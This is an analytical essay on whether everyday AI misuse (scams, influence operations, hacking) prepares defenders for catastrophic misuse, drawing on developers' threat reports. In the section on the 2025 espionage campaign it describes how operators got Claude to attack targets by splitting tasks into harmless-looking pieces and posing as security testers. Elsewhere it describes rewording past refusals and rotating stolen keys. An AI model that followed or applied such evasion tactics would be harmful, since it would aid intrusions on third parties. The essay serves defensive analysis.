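# Does minor AI misuse prepare defenders for catastrophic misuse?

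## The argument that small misuse prepares defenders for large misuse

People misuse AI systems every day, mostly for fraud, hacking, propaganda and abuse. AI developers catch some of these cases, close the accounts and adjust their defences. The inoculation argument is that this routine work also makes it less likely that somebody will use AI to kill a very large number of people. The name comes from comparing minor misuse to a mild infection that protects against a severe one. Critics answer that defences shaped by everyday misuse will miss the rare, skilled attacker who matters most.

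OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an everyday case of misuse. Scammers in Cambodia, probably in or around the city of Poipet, used a network of ChatGPT accounts to write and translate messages to their targets, run fake dating profiles, and produce images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the group to return, and passed on indicators, which are signs of misuse such as an address, an account detail or a pattern of behaviour. The scammers' own messages suggest that they were in touch with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

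The indicators are the most immediate gain for defenders, because other companies can use them to find the same group on their own services. Defenders also learn the scammers' method, which stays useful for longer. The network ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams side by side, and in each one the scammers contacted a stranger, stirred up a strong emotion and then asked for money. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had traced the same sequence in a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, and in at least six fake law firms that preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud. A detector that recognises the sequence has some chance of catching a scam with a new story.

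Some users in the Cambodian network also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and a few conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the material fits public reporting on scam compounds that hold workers by force. Harm of this kind is serious, even though it is minor compared with mass death.

### Terms

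Minor misuse means deliberate harmful use of an AI system whose damage is limited and recoverable, such as a scam, a data theft or a fake-news network. Catastrophic misuse means deliberate use of an AI system that contributes to mass death or comparable damage, for example through a biological weapon. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner has in mind single attacks that kill thousands or millions of people. Some cases fit neither definition well because the damage is hard to undo but far less severe than mass death. For example, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the Claude developer Anthropic, describes a hacking group with links to Russian espionage that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

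A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to prevent or detect misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Many add a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden. Developers also check who opens an account, ban accounts, and try to stop banned users from coming back. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

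All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor or ban users. People can adapt such a model to their own needs and, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out, remove its guardrails.

The inoculation argument has to apply to rare attackers who are skilled and patient, seek mass harm, and behave differently from most of the users developers ban.

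### The seven premises

Laid out in full, the argument has seven premises.

1. Defenders see enough misuse. Developers, police and other firms detect a share of it that is large and varied enough to learn from.
2. They turn what they see into better defences. Closing an account does not do this by itself; somebody has to retrain a classifier, rewrite a policy or fix a sign-up check.
3. Those defences transfer to rare attackers. What stops a scammer also helps to stop somebody who wants to build a weapon.
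4. Defenders gain more from each round than attackers do. A scammer who loses an account learns something too, namely what gave the account away.
5. The lessons spread to other firms and to the state.
6. Firms have reason to spend on the dangerous cases, and not just on the common ones that customers and journalists notice.
7. Real incidents teach what exercises cannot.

Developers already describe parts of this as how they work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's investigators, describes a loop in which they detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards and share what they learned. This corresponds to premises 1, 2 and 5. The safeguards are strengthened "to help prevent similar misuse", but the inoculation argument holds only if the improvements also help against dissimilar misuse,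 which nothing in the loop guarantees.

The conclusion depends on all of the first four premises. If defenders see little misuse, or see a lot but change nothing, their defenses improve little, if at all. If the improvements don't transfer to large misuse, they help only against small misuse such as scams. If attackers learn more from each ban than the developer does, handling small misuse leaves defenders at a greater disadvantage.

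Some invented figures show how transfer and attackers' learning interact. Suppose that a year of work on scams raises the share of scams a developer catches from 60% to 90%, and that without this work the developer would have caught 20% of rare attackers. If a tenth of the 30-point gain transfers, the developer catches 23% of rare attackers. But if rare attackers also learn enough from that year's bans to lower the rate by 5 points, the developer catches only 18%, less than it would have without the work. So the argument can hold even when transfer is weak, provided that attackers' learning lowers the rate by less than transfer raises it, and it can fail even while every published figure about scams improves.

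The argument needs premise 5, the spread of lessons, more when several companies have comparable models. If only one company had a model that could help with a mass-casualty weapon, its own learning might be enough. If several did, an attacker could go to the least careful one. OpenAI's February report describes a case of this kind. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help and that the refusal had done little to protect the prime minister.

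Premise 6, about spending, supports premise 3 in case improvements do not carry over automatically. If better scam detection improves the detection of rare attackers as a by-product, nobody needs a special reason to pay for it. If the improvement carries over only after separate work on biology or critical infrastructure, somebody has to fund that work, and the argument then depends on what companies find worth funding.

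Premise 7, that real incidents teach what exercises cannot, is needed only for the stronger of two claims. The weaker claim is that, since minor misuse will happen anyway, a developer that studies it may well be better prepared than one that ignores it. The stronger claim is that a world with plenty of minor misuse is safer than one without it. This requires premise 7 because, if developers could learn the same things by paying people to attack their systems, real scams would add no safety.

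### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes partly from how developers justify releasing their systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about malicious use. It has since adopted "iterative deployment", releasing systems step by step so that it can learn about misuse from real use and society has time to adapt. OpenAI's reasoning assumes that progress is continuous, so that experience with the current system is a guide to the next one. The inoculation argument also assumes that experience with ordinary criminals is a guide to a rare attacker using the same system.

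Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from research on societal adaptation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures at the first two stages change the capability or who can access it. Adaptation covers society's measures at the last three stages, which take the capability and its spread as given.

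Adaptation in this sense takes three forms, which the paper illustrates with spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages written for a particular target. A company can make the attack harder to attempt, for instance by keeping its employees' names and contact details private (avoid). It can make an attempt less likely to succeed by training employees to recognise such messages and restricting access to its most sensitive files (defend). It can also limit the damage after a break-in, for instance by keeping false documents among the real ones on its servers (remedy). *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion piece, gives insurance and compensation for fraud victims as another remedy. Society has to repeatedly identify and assess the risks, find possible responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience.

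The paper does not support the whole inoculation argument, even though its cycle looks a lot like premises 1 and 2. Incidents are only one input to the cycle, alongside predictions made before a system exists, tests before its release and data on how people ordinarily use it. The paper also does not count filters on a model's inputs and outputs, or the removal of abusive customers, as adaptation. It classes them as changes to the capability and its spread, yet these are the safeguards that a developer improves after catching a scammer.

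Their historical parallels do not fill the gap either. Bernardi and colleagues point to the decline in pedestrian collisions and smoking in Britain, and the companion piece notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and drink-driving laws all played a part. But engineers and lawmakers were studying crashes to make crashes rarer and less deadly. The inoculation argument needs a case where lessons from minor harms helped prevent a much worse harm of a different kind. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some harms could be permanent if society fails to interrupt them in time, and learning afterwards is of little use against those. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that tracking AI incidents "helps build response capacity". That supports learning from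 incidents in general, but leaves open how far lessons from one kind of harm apply to another.

Toner addresses how much time defenders have. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly after the first developer achieves it, so an ability that only a leading company has today will soon be cheap and widespread. Toner calls the period in between an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests using it to educate the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines that work against many pathogens. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier or slightly delaying its spread.

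In Toner's argument, the knowledge defenders use during the buffer comes from forecasts and from uplift trials, experiments that measure how much more harm a person could do with AI than without it. Defenders can act on a trial's results before any criminal has tried to misuse AI, so the argument does not depend on minor misuse. Toner does not promise that the approach will work, because the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together.

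Recent measurements suggest that open-weight models lag the best closed models by only a short time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model with the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model it had tested, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

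This limits what inoculation can do even if it works. A developer might learn from a year of minor misuse and build excellent classifiers, but these protect only the abilities that open-weight models lack. Once an open-weight model catches up, an attacker who needs only those abilities can use it and avoid the classifiers. Better DNA screening, by contrast, works regardless of which model the attacker used. Lessons from minor misuse are therefore more useful if they reach laboratories, banks and public agencies than if they stay with the developer, so the spread of lessons matters more than the list of premises suggests.

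The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows the harmful plan. In their view, training a model to refuse creates "friction against casual threat actors" but will never be a reliable barrier. The main defences against phishing are email filters, browser protections and staff training, which took decades to develop against human attackers.

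Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their definition of resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. They claim that whatever society does against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also be effective against bioterrorism with AI. These defenses would carry over from an attack without AI to the same attack with AI, but the inoculation argument needs preparation for one kind of attack to carry over to another kind. Somebody could accept everything that Narayanan and Kapoor write about bioterrorism and still doubt that anyone learns how to prevent it by dealing with romance scams.

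Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to the inoculation argument in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Early internet worms, programs that spread themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. These harmful but survivable attacks left the world better defended. Kapoor and Narayanan add that attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also stress that resilience takes planning and money, and that governments have been slow to provide either. So even the most favorable precedent gives no reason to expect protection to build up by itself, and its defenders could recover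 from the early attacks.

### Warning shots and forecasts

The inoculation argument is different from the idea of a warning shot, a small disaster that shocks politicians or the public into acting, though people often confuse the two. Inoculation depends on defenders learning from misuse, which they can do even when a case never makes the news. OpenAI could ban the Cambodian network and pass on its indicators without any minister hearing of it. A warning shot has to attract attention, and it could lead to a strict new law even if engineers learned nothing from it.

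Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Will there be warning shots?* says the world has met the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug". Those signs are laboratory cases in which AI systems lied to their developers or tried to escape their control, which is a separate problem from misuse by people. If the same indifference holds for misuse, a political awakening would be less likely, but premises 1 to 4 would be unaffected. Premise 5 would be weaker, since some lessons reach the state only if politicians vote for money or new powers. Frequent minor misuse could even train investigators while dulling the public's alarm, because a steady run of scams becomes familiar.

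A separate claim is that more minor misuse is a sign that a catastrophe will come sooner. This could be true if, for example, both grow with the number of capable models and willing criminals. The claim is in tension with the inoculation argument, in which more minor misuse means less danger. Both could still be true, since rising misuse could reveal a growing threat and also improve the response to it. The number of incidents would then be a poor guide to which effect is larger. A fall in reported scams would be just as hard to interpret, since it could result from better safeguards, fewer criminals, or criminals moving to open-weight models.

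A separate policy argument sounds similar. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* discusses whether society should accept some risk of misuse "in order to preserve resilience and reduce centralisation". The trade-off is between misuse and the dangers of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Someone could favour wide access for that reason and still think that scams teach defenders nothing useful about mass-casualty attacks. A developer who believes that small misuse prepares defenders could also ban every scammer on sight, since it can still learn from cases it has stopped.

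### The vaccine analogy

A vaccine works because the mild agent and the severe one share features that the immune system can recognise. Edward Jenner's vaccine used cowpox, a mild disease, to protect people against smallpox, and it succeeded because the two viruses are closely related. An unrelated mild disease, such as a cold, would not have protected them. Vaccine makers choose material for this resemblance, then compare infections among people who received the vaccine and people who did not.

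Criminals misuse AI mostly for money, so nobody selects the incidents for their resemblance to a catastrophe. Defenders also learn only from the incidents that existing methods can detect. They learn least from a patient attacker who sends few requests, uses one plausible account and never repeats a pattern, because that attacker is hard to find. Detection may well select against incidents that resemble a catastrophe, whereas a vaccine maker selects for similarity to the severe disease.

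How far the analogy holds depends on what a scammer and a rare attacker have in common. Both may need a false identity, a way around a ban, a jailbreak, or a method of splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and a safeguard aimed at those tactics could work against either. Other features are specific to scams, such as hundreds of conversations, stock phrases about guaranteed returns, and a demand for payment. A classifier that relies on these features would miss a conversation about growing a pathogen, and tuning it more closely to scams, a form of overfitting, would not help.

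The analogy also leaves out the opponent's ability to learn. Viruses mutate, but attackers can also study published defenses and their own failures. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. Knowledge about misuse is also scattered across companies and public agencies that may not share it with each other, unlike immunity, which is contained in one body.

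Defenders can make their experience somewhat more like a vaccine by choosing which cases to study most. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected them as the most notable and novel. Biological misuse is among the seven areas covered. A company that assigns its best investigators to the few cases closest to mass harm is deliberately choosing its exposure, as a vaccine maker does. But it then learns mainly from those few cases, and the many scams, which gave the inoculation argument much of its appeal, add less than the argument suggests.

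## How much misuse is detected, and how often the user is a state

The inoculation argument depends on defenders seeing enough misuse, of enough kinds, to learn from it. AI companies catch a lot of misuse, but nobody knows what share they miss, and the cases they catch are not a representative sample.

### How cases come to light

Automated systems are often the first to detect misuse. Anthropic found an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia through its internal detections, then used the indicators it recovered to map the rest of the operation, which included about a thousand fake accounts on X. Influence operations can be easier to catch while operators are still preparing them. An AI developer may see the operators choosing targets and drafting material, while a social media company usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating.

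Investigators also search for misuse themselves. Anthropic's staff were already studying influence operations in one region when they found an account that supplied about 70 fake news sites. The sites looked independent, but they had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other and all ran on the same hosting setup.

Other cases start with a tip. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned group that had returned to its platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. The case of the Cambodian scammers also began with a lead from WhatsApp.

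Many operators give themselves away. Three Iranian propaganda teams used foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), but then repeatedly told Claude where they worked. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and those updates exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

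Even a small use of AI can expose a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators traced some AI-generated social media posts to the "International Burke Institute", a supposed research institute in Israel. ChatGPT had not written the institute's articles. Of the 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The institute also listed as experts at least three people with ties to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of the three had ever heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

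Detection can also come late. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group of accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese police and state security offices. One user got past Claude's refusal by rewording the request, and no safeguard stopped another from getting help over many sessions. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with local models, so the ban did not affect it. Defenders can still learn from a case like this, but only after the damage is done.

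### What the companies count

OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, according to the October 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Its 2026 publications add at least 14 cases: eight in February, two in June, one in August, two in October, and the Cambodian scam network. Adding the two figures would give only a rough total, because a case study does not always correspond to one network.

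Anthropic also publishes a count of banned accounts, which is much larger. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals (about 3.5% of bans), and 42,000 succeeded (about 11% of appeals, or 0.4% of all bans).

The 11.4 million includes bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or connecting from countries it does not serve, so it is not a count of harmful users. The 0.4% is not the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a defence wrongly flags, because calculating that rate requires knowing how many harmless accounts Anthropic checked and how many of the people who never appealed had done nothing wrong. Somebody running thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

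Anthropic's child-safety figures show more clearly what its detectors find. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images. A classifier that looks for unknown images produced 2,018 reports, or 13%. The company finds far more known material than new material, but it is unclear from the figures whether known images are more common or easier to catch.

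Google's threat reports help defenders understand how attackers' methods are changing, but they do not measure how many users a company has caught. The September issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the misuse of Gemini, Google's own model, and of other companies' tools. According to Townsend's summary in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), it reported that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. The November issue described attackers moving from simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together with little supervision.

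Adding these figures together would be a mistake because one person or company can have many accounts. A single propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In another case, Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude. The accounts linked to a case also may not all have been misused. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

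A network is a set of accounts that investigators believe are working together, so its size depends partly on their judgement. Named groups are defined even more loosely. Anthropic gives each actor a "GTG" (Generative Threat Group) number, but one number covers several separate clusters of suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters.

The same operation can also appear in several companies' figures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and that operators may use different AI models for different steps. The makers of a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for their human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. If all three companies banned them, adding up the companies' figures would count one operation three times.

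### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known state-linked case is the one Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and disclosed the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that it could carry out most of an attack on its own. To get past Claude's training, they split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences.

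Claude first examined a target's systems and picked out the most valuable databases. It then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected usernames and passwords, and used these to reach further into the network. Finally it extracted data, sorted it by intelligence value and wrote up the results for later use. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

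The campaign succeeded against a few targets. Claude sometimes invented login details, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The case gives premise 1 some support, because a developer caught a capable state-backed group and learned a new method of attack from it. But the operators sent thousands of requests, often several per second, unlike a patient attacker who sends a few careful questions.

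By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing the same method in every class of actor it investigated, and free software reproduced much of the system that GTG-1002 had needed to build. One French-speaking activist used stolen access to AI models to target 42 political parties, media outlets and others, and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic's investigators concluded that a sophisticated attack is no longer good evidence that a state is behind it.

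### The Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes two influence campaigns, which the company named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators invented a woman called Mia Clark and presented her as the head of the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. They hired local researchers, who produced most of the centre's material and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed pay scales, hiring and dismissals. OpenAI inferred from these reports that the Russians probably controlled the centre.

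The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, although the group also interfered in politics in Argentina and Bolivia. It used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the fake recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, an employee of the state water company appeared to claim that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

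The influence operation Bogus Bylines used seven fake journalists to offer news sites articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that nearly 100 of their articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write to editors and draft internal reports. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

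OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Most of the campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2, but it gave Dark Clark a 5 and Bogus Bylines a 4. The Iranian articles that OpenAI identified date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had been placing articles for about 15 months when OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI evidently does not detect every operation before it reaches an audience.

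### How firmly companies link users to states

The table lists the main cases that Anthropic and OpenAI linked to a state, or to a country known for state-run operations, between November 2025 and October 2026. It includes two Chinese campaigns from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The dates are publication dates.

| Company and date | Country | Activity | How confident the company is |
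|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | China | Hacking of companies and government agencies (GTG-1002) | High confidence in state sponsorship |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | China | Planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister | Links the user to Chinese law enforcement |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | China | Posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills | Likely a private company working for provincial governments |
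| OpenAI, June 2026 | China | Posts and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy | Likely supported the Communist Party's interests; exact employer unknown |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Russia | Promotion of a fake research institute | Operators very likely in Russia; no state body named |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russia | Espionage against Ukrainian and European governments | Consistent with public reporting on a known Russian group |
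| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russia | Propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | Calls it state-directed, without a confidence level |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russia | Articles and scripts for state media | High confidence that state media received the material |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Iran | Propaganda plans for three institutions | Ties each operation to a named state body |
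| Anthropic, September 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and critics at the UN | High confidence in a link to government officials |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Attempts to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Calls it government-aligned; low confidence that a contractor ran it |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Files on religious leaders across Asia | Believes it was a government-aligned intelligence operation |
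| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Monitoring of dissidents and petitioners | Links the accounts to local police and state security |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Briefings on dissidents and foreign media | Medium confidence that a contractor worked for the government |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Iran | Surveillance tools, including a malicious browser extension | High confidence in a link to paramilitary security bodies |
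| Anthropic, September 2026 | Mali | National phone-surveillance platform | Likely a consultant working with state intelligence |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan | Assesses that the user was a military-industrial researcher |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Russia | Dark Clark | Evidence of ties to a successor of Wagner; no agency named |
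| OpenAI, October 2026 | Iran | Bogus Bylines | Accounts appeared to come from Iran; no client identified |

The entries in the last column do not all describe the same thing. Evidence that an operator works in Russia, such as language, working habits or the route of an internet connection, does not show that the Russian government employs that person. Evidence of who employs an operator does not always show who ordered the work. Johnson reported that Bogus Bylines looked to OpenAI like a commercial firm running a campaign for a client. A government that hires such a firm can deny involvement, and the AI company has good evidence about the firm but little about its client.

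Confidence can also differ between claims about the same case. In the Syrian case, Anthropic was confident enough to call the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but had low confidence about whether the operator was a contractor or state security itself. Anthropic's wording on GTG-1002 has also become less certain. It attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group with high confidence in November 2025, but called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026.

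In published cases of misuse, the user is quite often a state. Four of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report involved governments, state institutions or state media, and the company described nearly all the operators in its surveillance section as state-aligned. But states must make up a very small share of all banned accounts. Anthropic attributed four accounts to the Russian state-media operation, three to the Iranian propaganda teams and 16 to the Iranian surveillance units, for a total of 23, while it banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year. Some state-linked groups used many more accounts, and others surely went unnoticed, but the gap is too large for published cases to resemble ordinary bans.

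### Why detections do not measure prevalence

Companies choose which cases to publish. Of the ten case studies in the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), six concerned influence operations and only one was labeled a scam. Scams are more common than that suggests, but a foreign propaganda campaign makes a more interesting case study than another romance fraud, and other companies may learn more from it. Commercial motives can also influence what companies publish. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post accompanying its November report, discussed attackers' growing use of automation and also promoted Google's own security product.

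The number of detected cases can rise without any rise in misuse, because companies get better at finding it or start looking in new places. Anthropic's September report was its first to cover conventional weapons, with six cases from China, Russia and Yemen. Some of that work may well be new, but earlier cases may also have gone undetected.

Careless users are easier to catch, so they make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases. The Iranian teams named their employers, and the Russian operatives wrote reports about staff pay. An operator who had avoided these mistakes might still be active. This bias is a bigger problem for the inoculation argument than a low detection rate would be. Companies that caught a random tenth of all misuse could still learn a lot about the rest, but they would learn much less about careful users if the tenth they caught were mostly careless ones.

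Users of open-weight models do not appear in these figures unless they also use a company's service. OpenAI noted that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models run on local computers, but it could not explain why the two groups it caught in June had used ChatGPT instead. The Chinese researcher who wrote the air-defence software also ran another model on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only the work that went through Claude.

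So premise 1 is partly true. Companies see enough fraud, propaganda and hacking to study how common methods change, and they sometimes catch skilled state-backed groups. The evidence is much weaker for careful users with unusual aims. Even the few biological cases Anthropic has published involve working scientists whom the company does not accuse of intending harm.

### Estimating what nobody has caught

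Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, could in principle also estimate the number of groups misusing AI. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. If many of the fish in the second catch carry marks, the first catch must have included a large share of the population.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one company finds 40 groups and another finds 30, with 12 groups appearing on both lists. Let A and B be the two companies' counts, C the overlap and N the estimated total:

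N = A × B / C = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The first company found 12 of the second company's 30 groups, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all groups, there are 100 in total, because it found 40. Together the companies know of 58 different groups (40 + 30 − 12), which would leave 42 that neither has found.

The formula assumes that each company's chance of finding a group is unrelated to whether the other company has found it. That fails if both tend to catch the same careless groups. Imagine that there are really 140 groups, 40 careless and 100 careful:

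| | Careless groups | Careful groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Found by the first company | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the second company | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Within each type, one company's chance of finding a group doesn't depend on whether the other company finds it. For instance, each company finds half of the careless groups, so a quarter are found by both. The totals are still 40, 30 and 12, and the formula still gives 100, which is 40 too few. The careless groups make up most of the overlap, and a large overlap makes the companies' coverage look better than it is. Adding 500 groups that use only open-weight models would make the error far larger without changing any of the three counts.

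Sharing information has a similar effect. When OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign, the second discovery depended on the first. Tips like this help defenders, but they increase the overlap and push the estimate down.

Other errors push the estimate up. Some groups may use only one company's model, which makes the overlap smaller than chance would produce. Companies may also fail to notice that they have caught the same group under different names. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked the actor behind "A2Z", an operation it had disrupted the year before, to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

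Even with full details, the companies would have to agree on what counts as one group. Anthropic traced the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind Dark Clark. Politology would appear on both lists if the companies counted organisations, but they would have no match here if they counted operations. In the invented example, one more match, 13 instead of 12, lowers the estimate from 100 to about 92.

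## How a detected incident becomes a stronger safeguard

To turn a case of misuse into a better defence, as premise 2 requires, somebody has to work out what the user did, describe it in a form a detector can use, and change the detector without blocking harmless users. Any of these steps can fail, and until all three are finished, the same method may still work for somebody else.

### From the flag to the ban

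The process starts when a person or an automated system flags a case, and failures at this step are hard to notice. A classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error message, as Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The developer finds out only when somebody checks the classifier's decisions, which may be days or weeks later.

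A person then usually has to look at the case. Social media offers a rough idea of how long this takes. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that labels such as "threat" and "rude" took a median of hours to days to appear on the social network Bluesky, probably because people were reviewing the posts.

Investigators may also lack the detail they need. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had banned more accounts, but the analysis includes only those whose activity Anthropic knew well enough to classify. Banning users on less evidence still stops them, but the developer learns little about their methods.

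The ban also stops the developer from seeing what the user does next, and it works poorly when the account belongs to somebody else. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had stolen a company's access key for AI models and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist who targeted political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. When a developer studies the history of such an account, some of the activity it sees is the victim's.

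After a ban, investigators search for linked accounts and websites. The operators of fake news sites covering Congo and Rwanda used one host and registered all the web addresses within ten weeks. This helped Anthropic trace the sites to a French advertising agency. An operator who used several hosts and spread the registrations over a year would have left fewer connections between the sites.

### From the ban to the new classifier

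The next step is to extract a pattern. After removing the account behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated detections from the operators' behaviour. A pattern needs to be broad enough to catch more than the same group again, without also catching harmless users.

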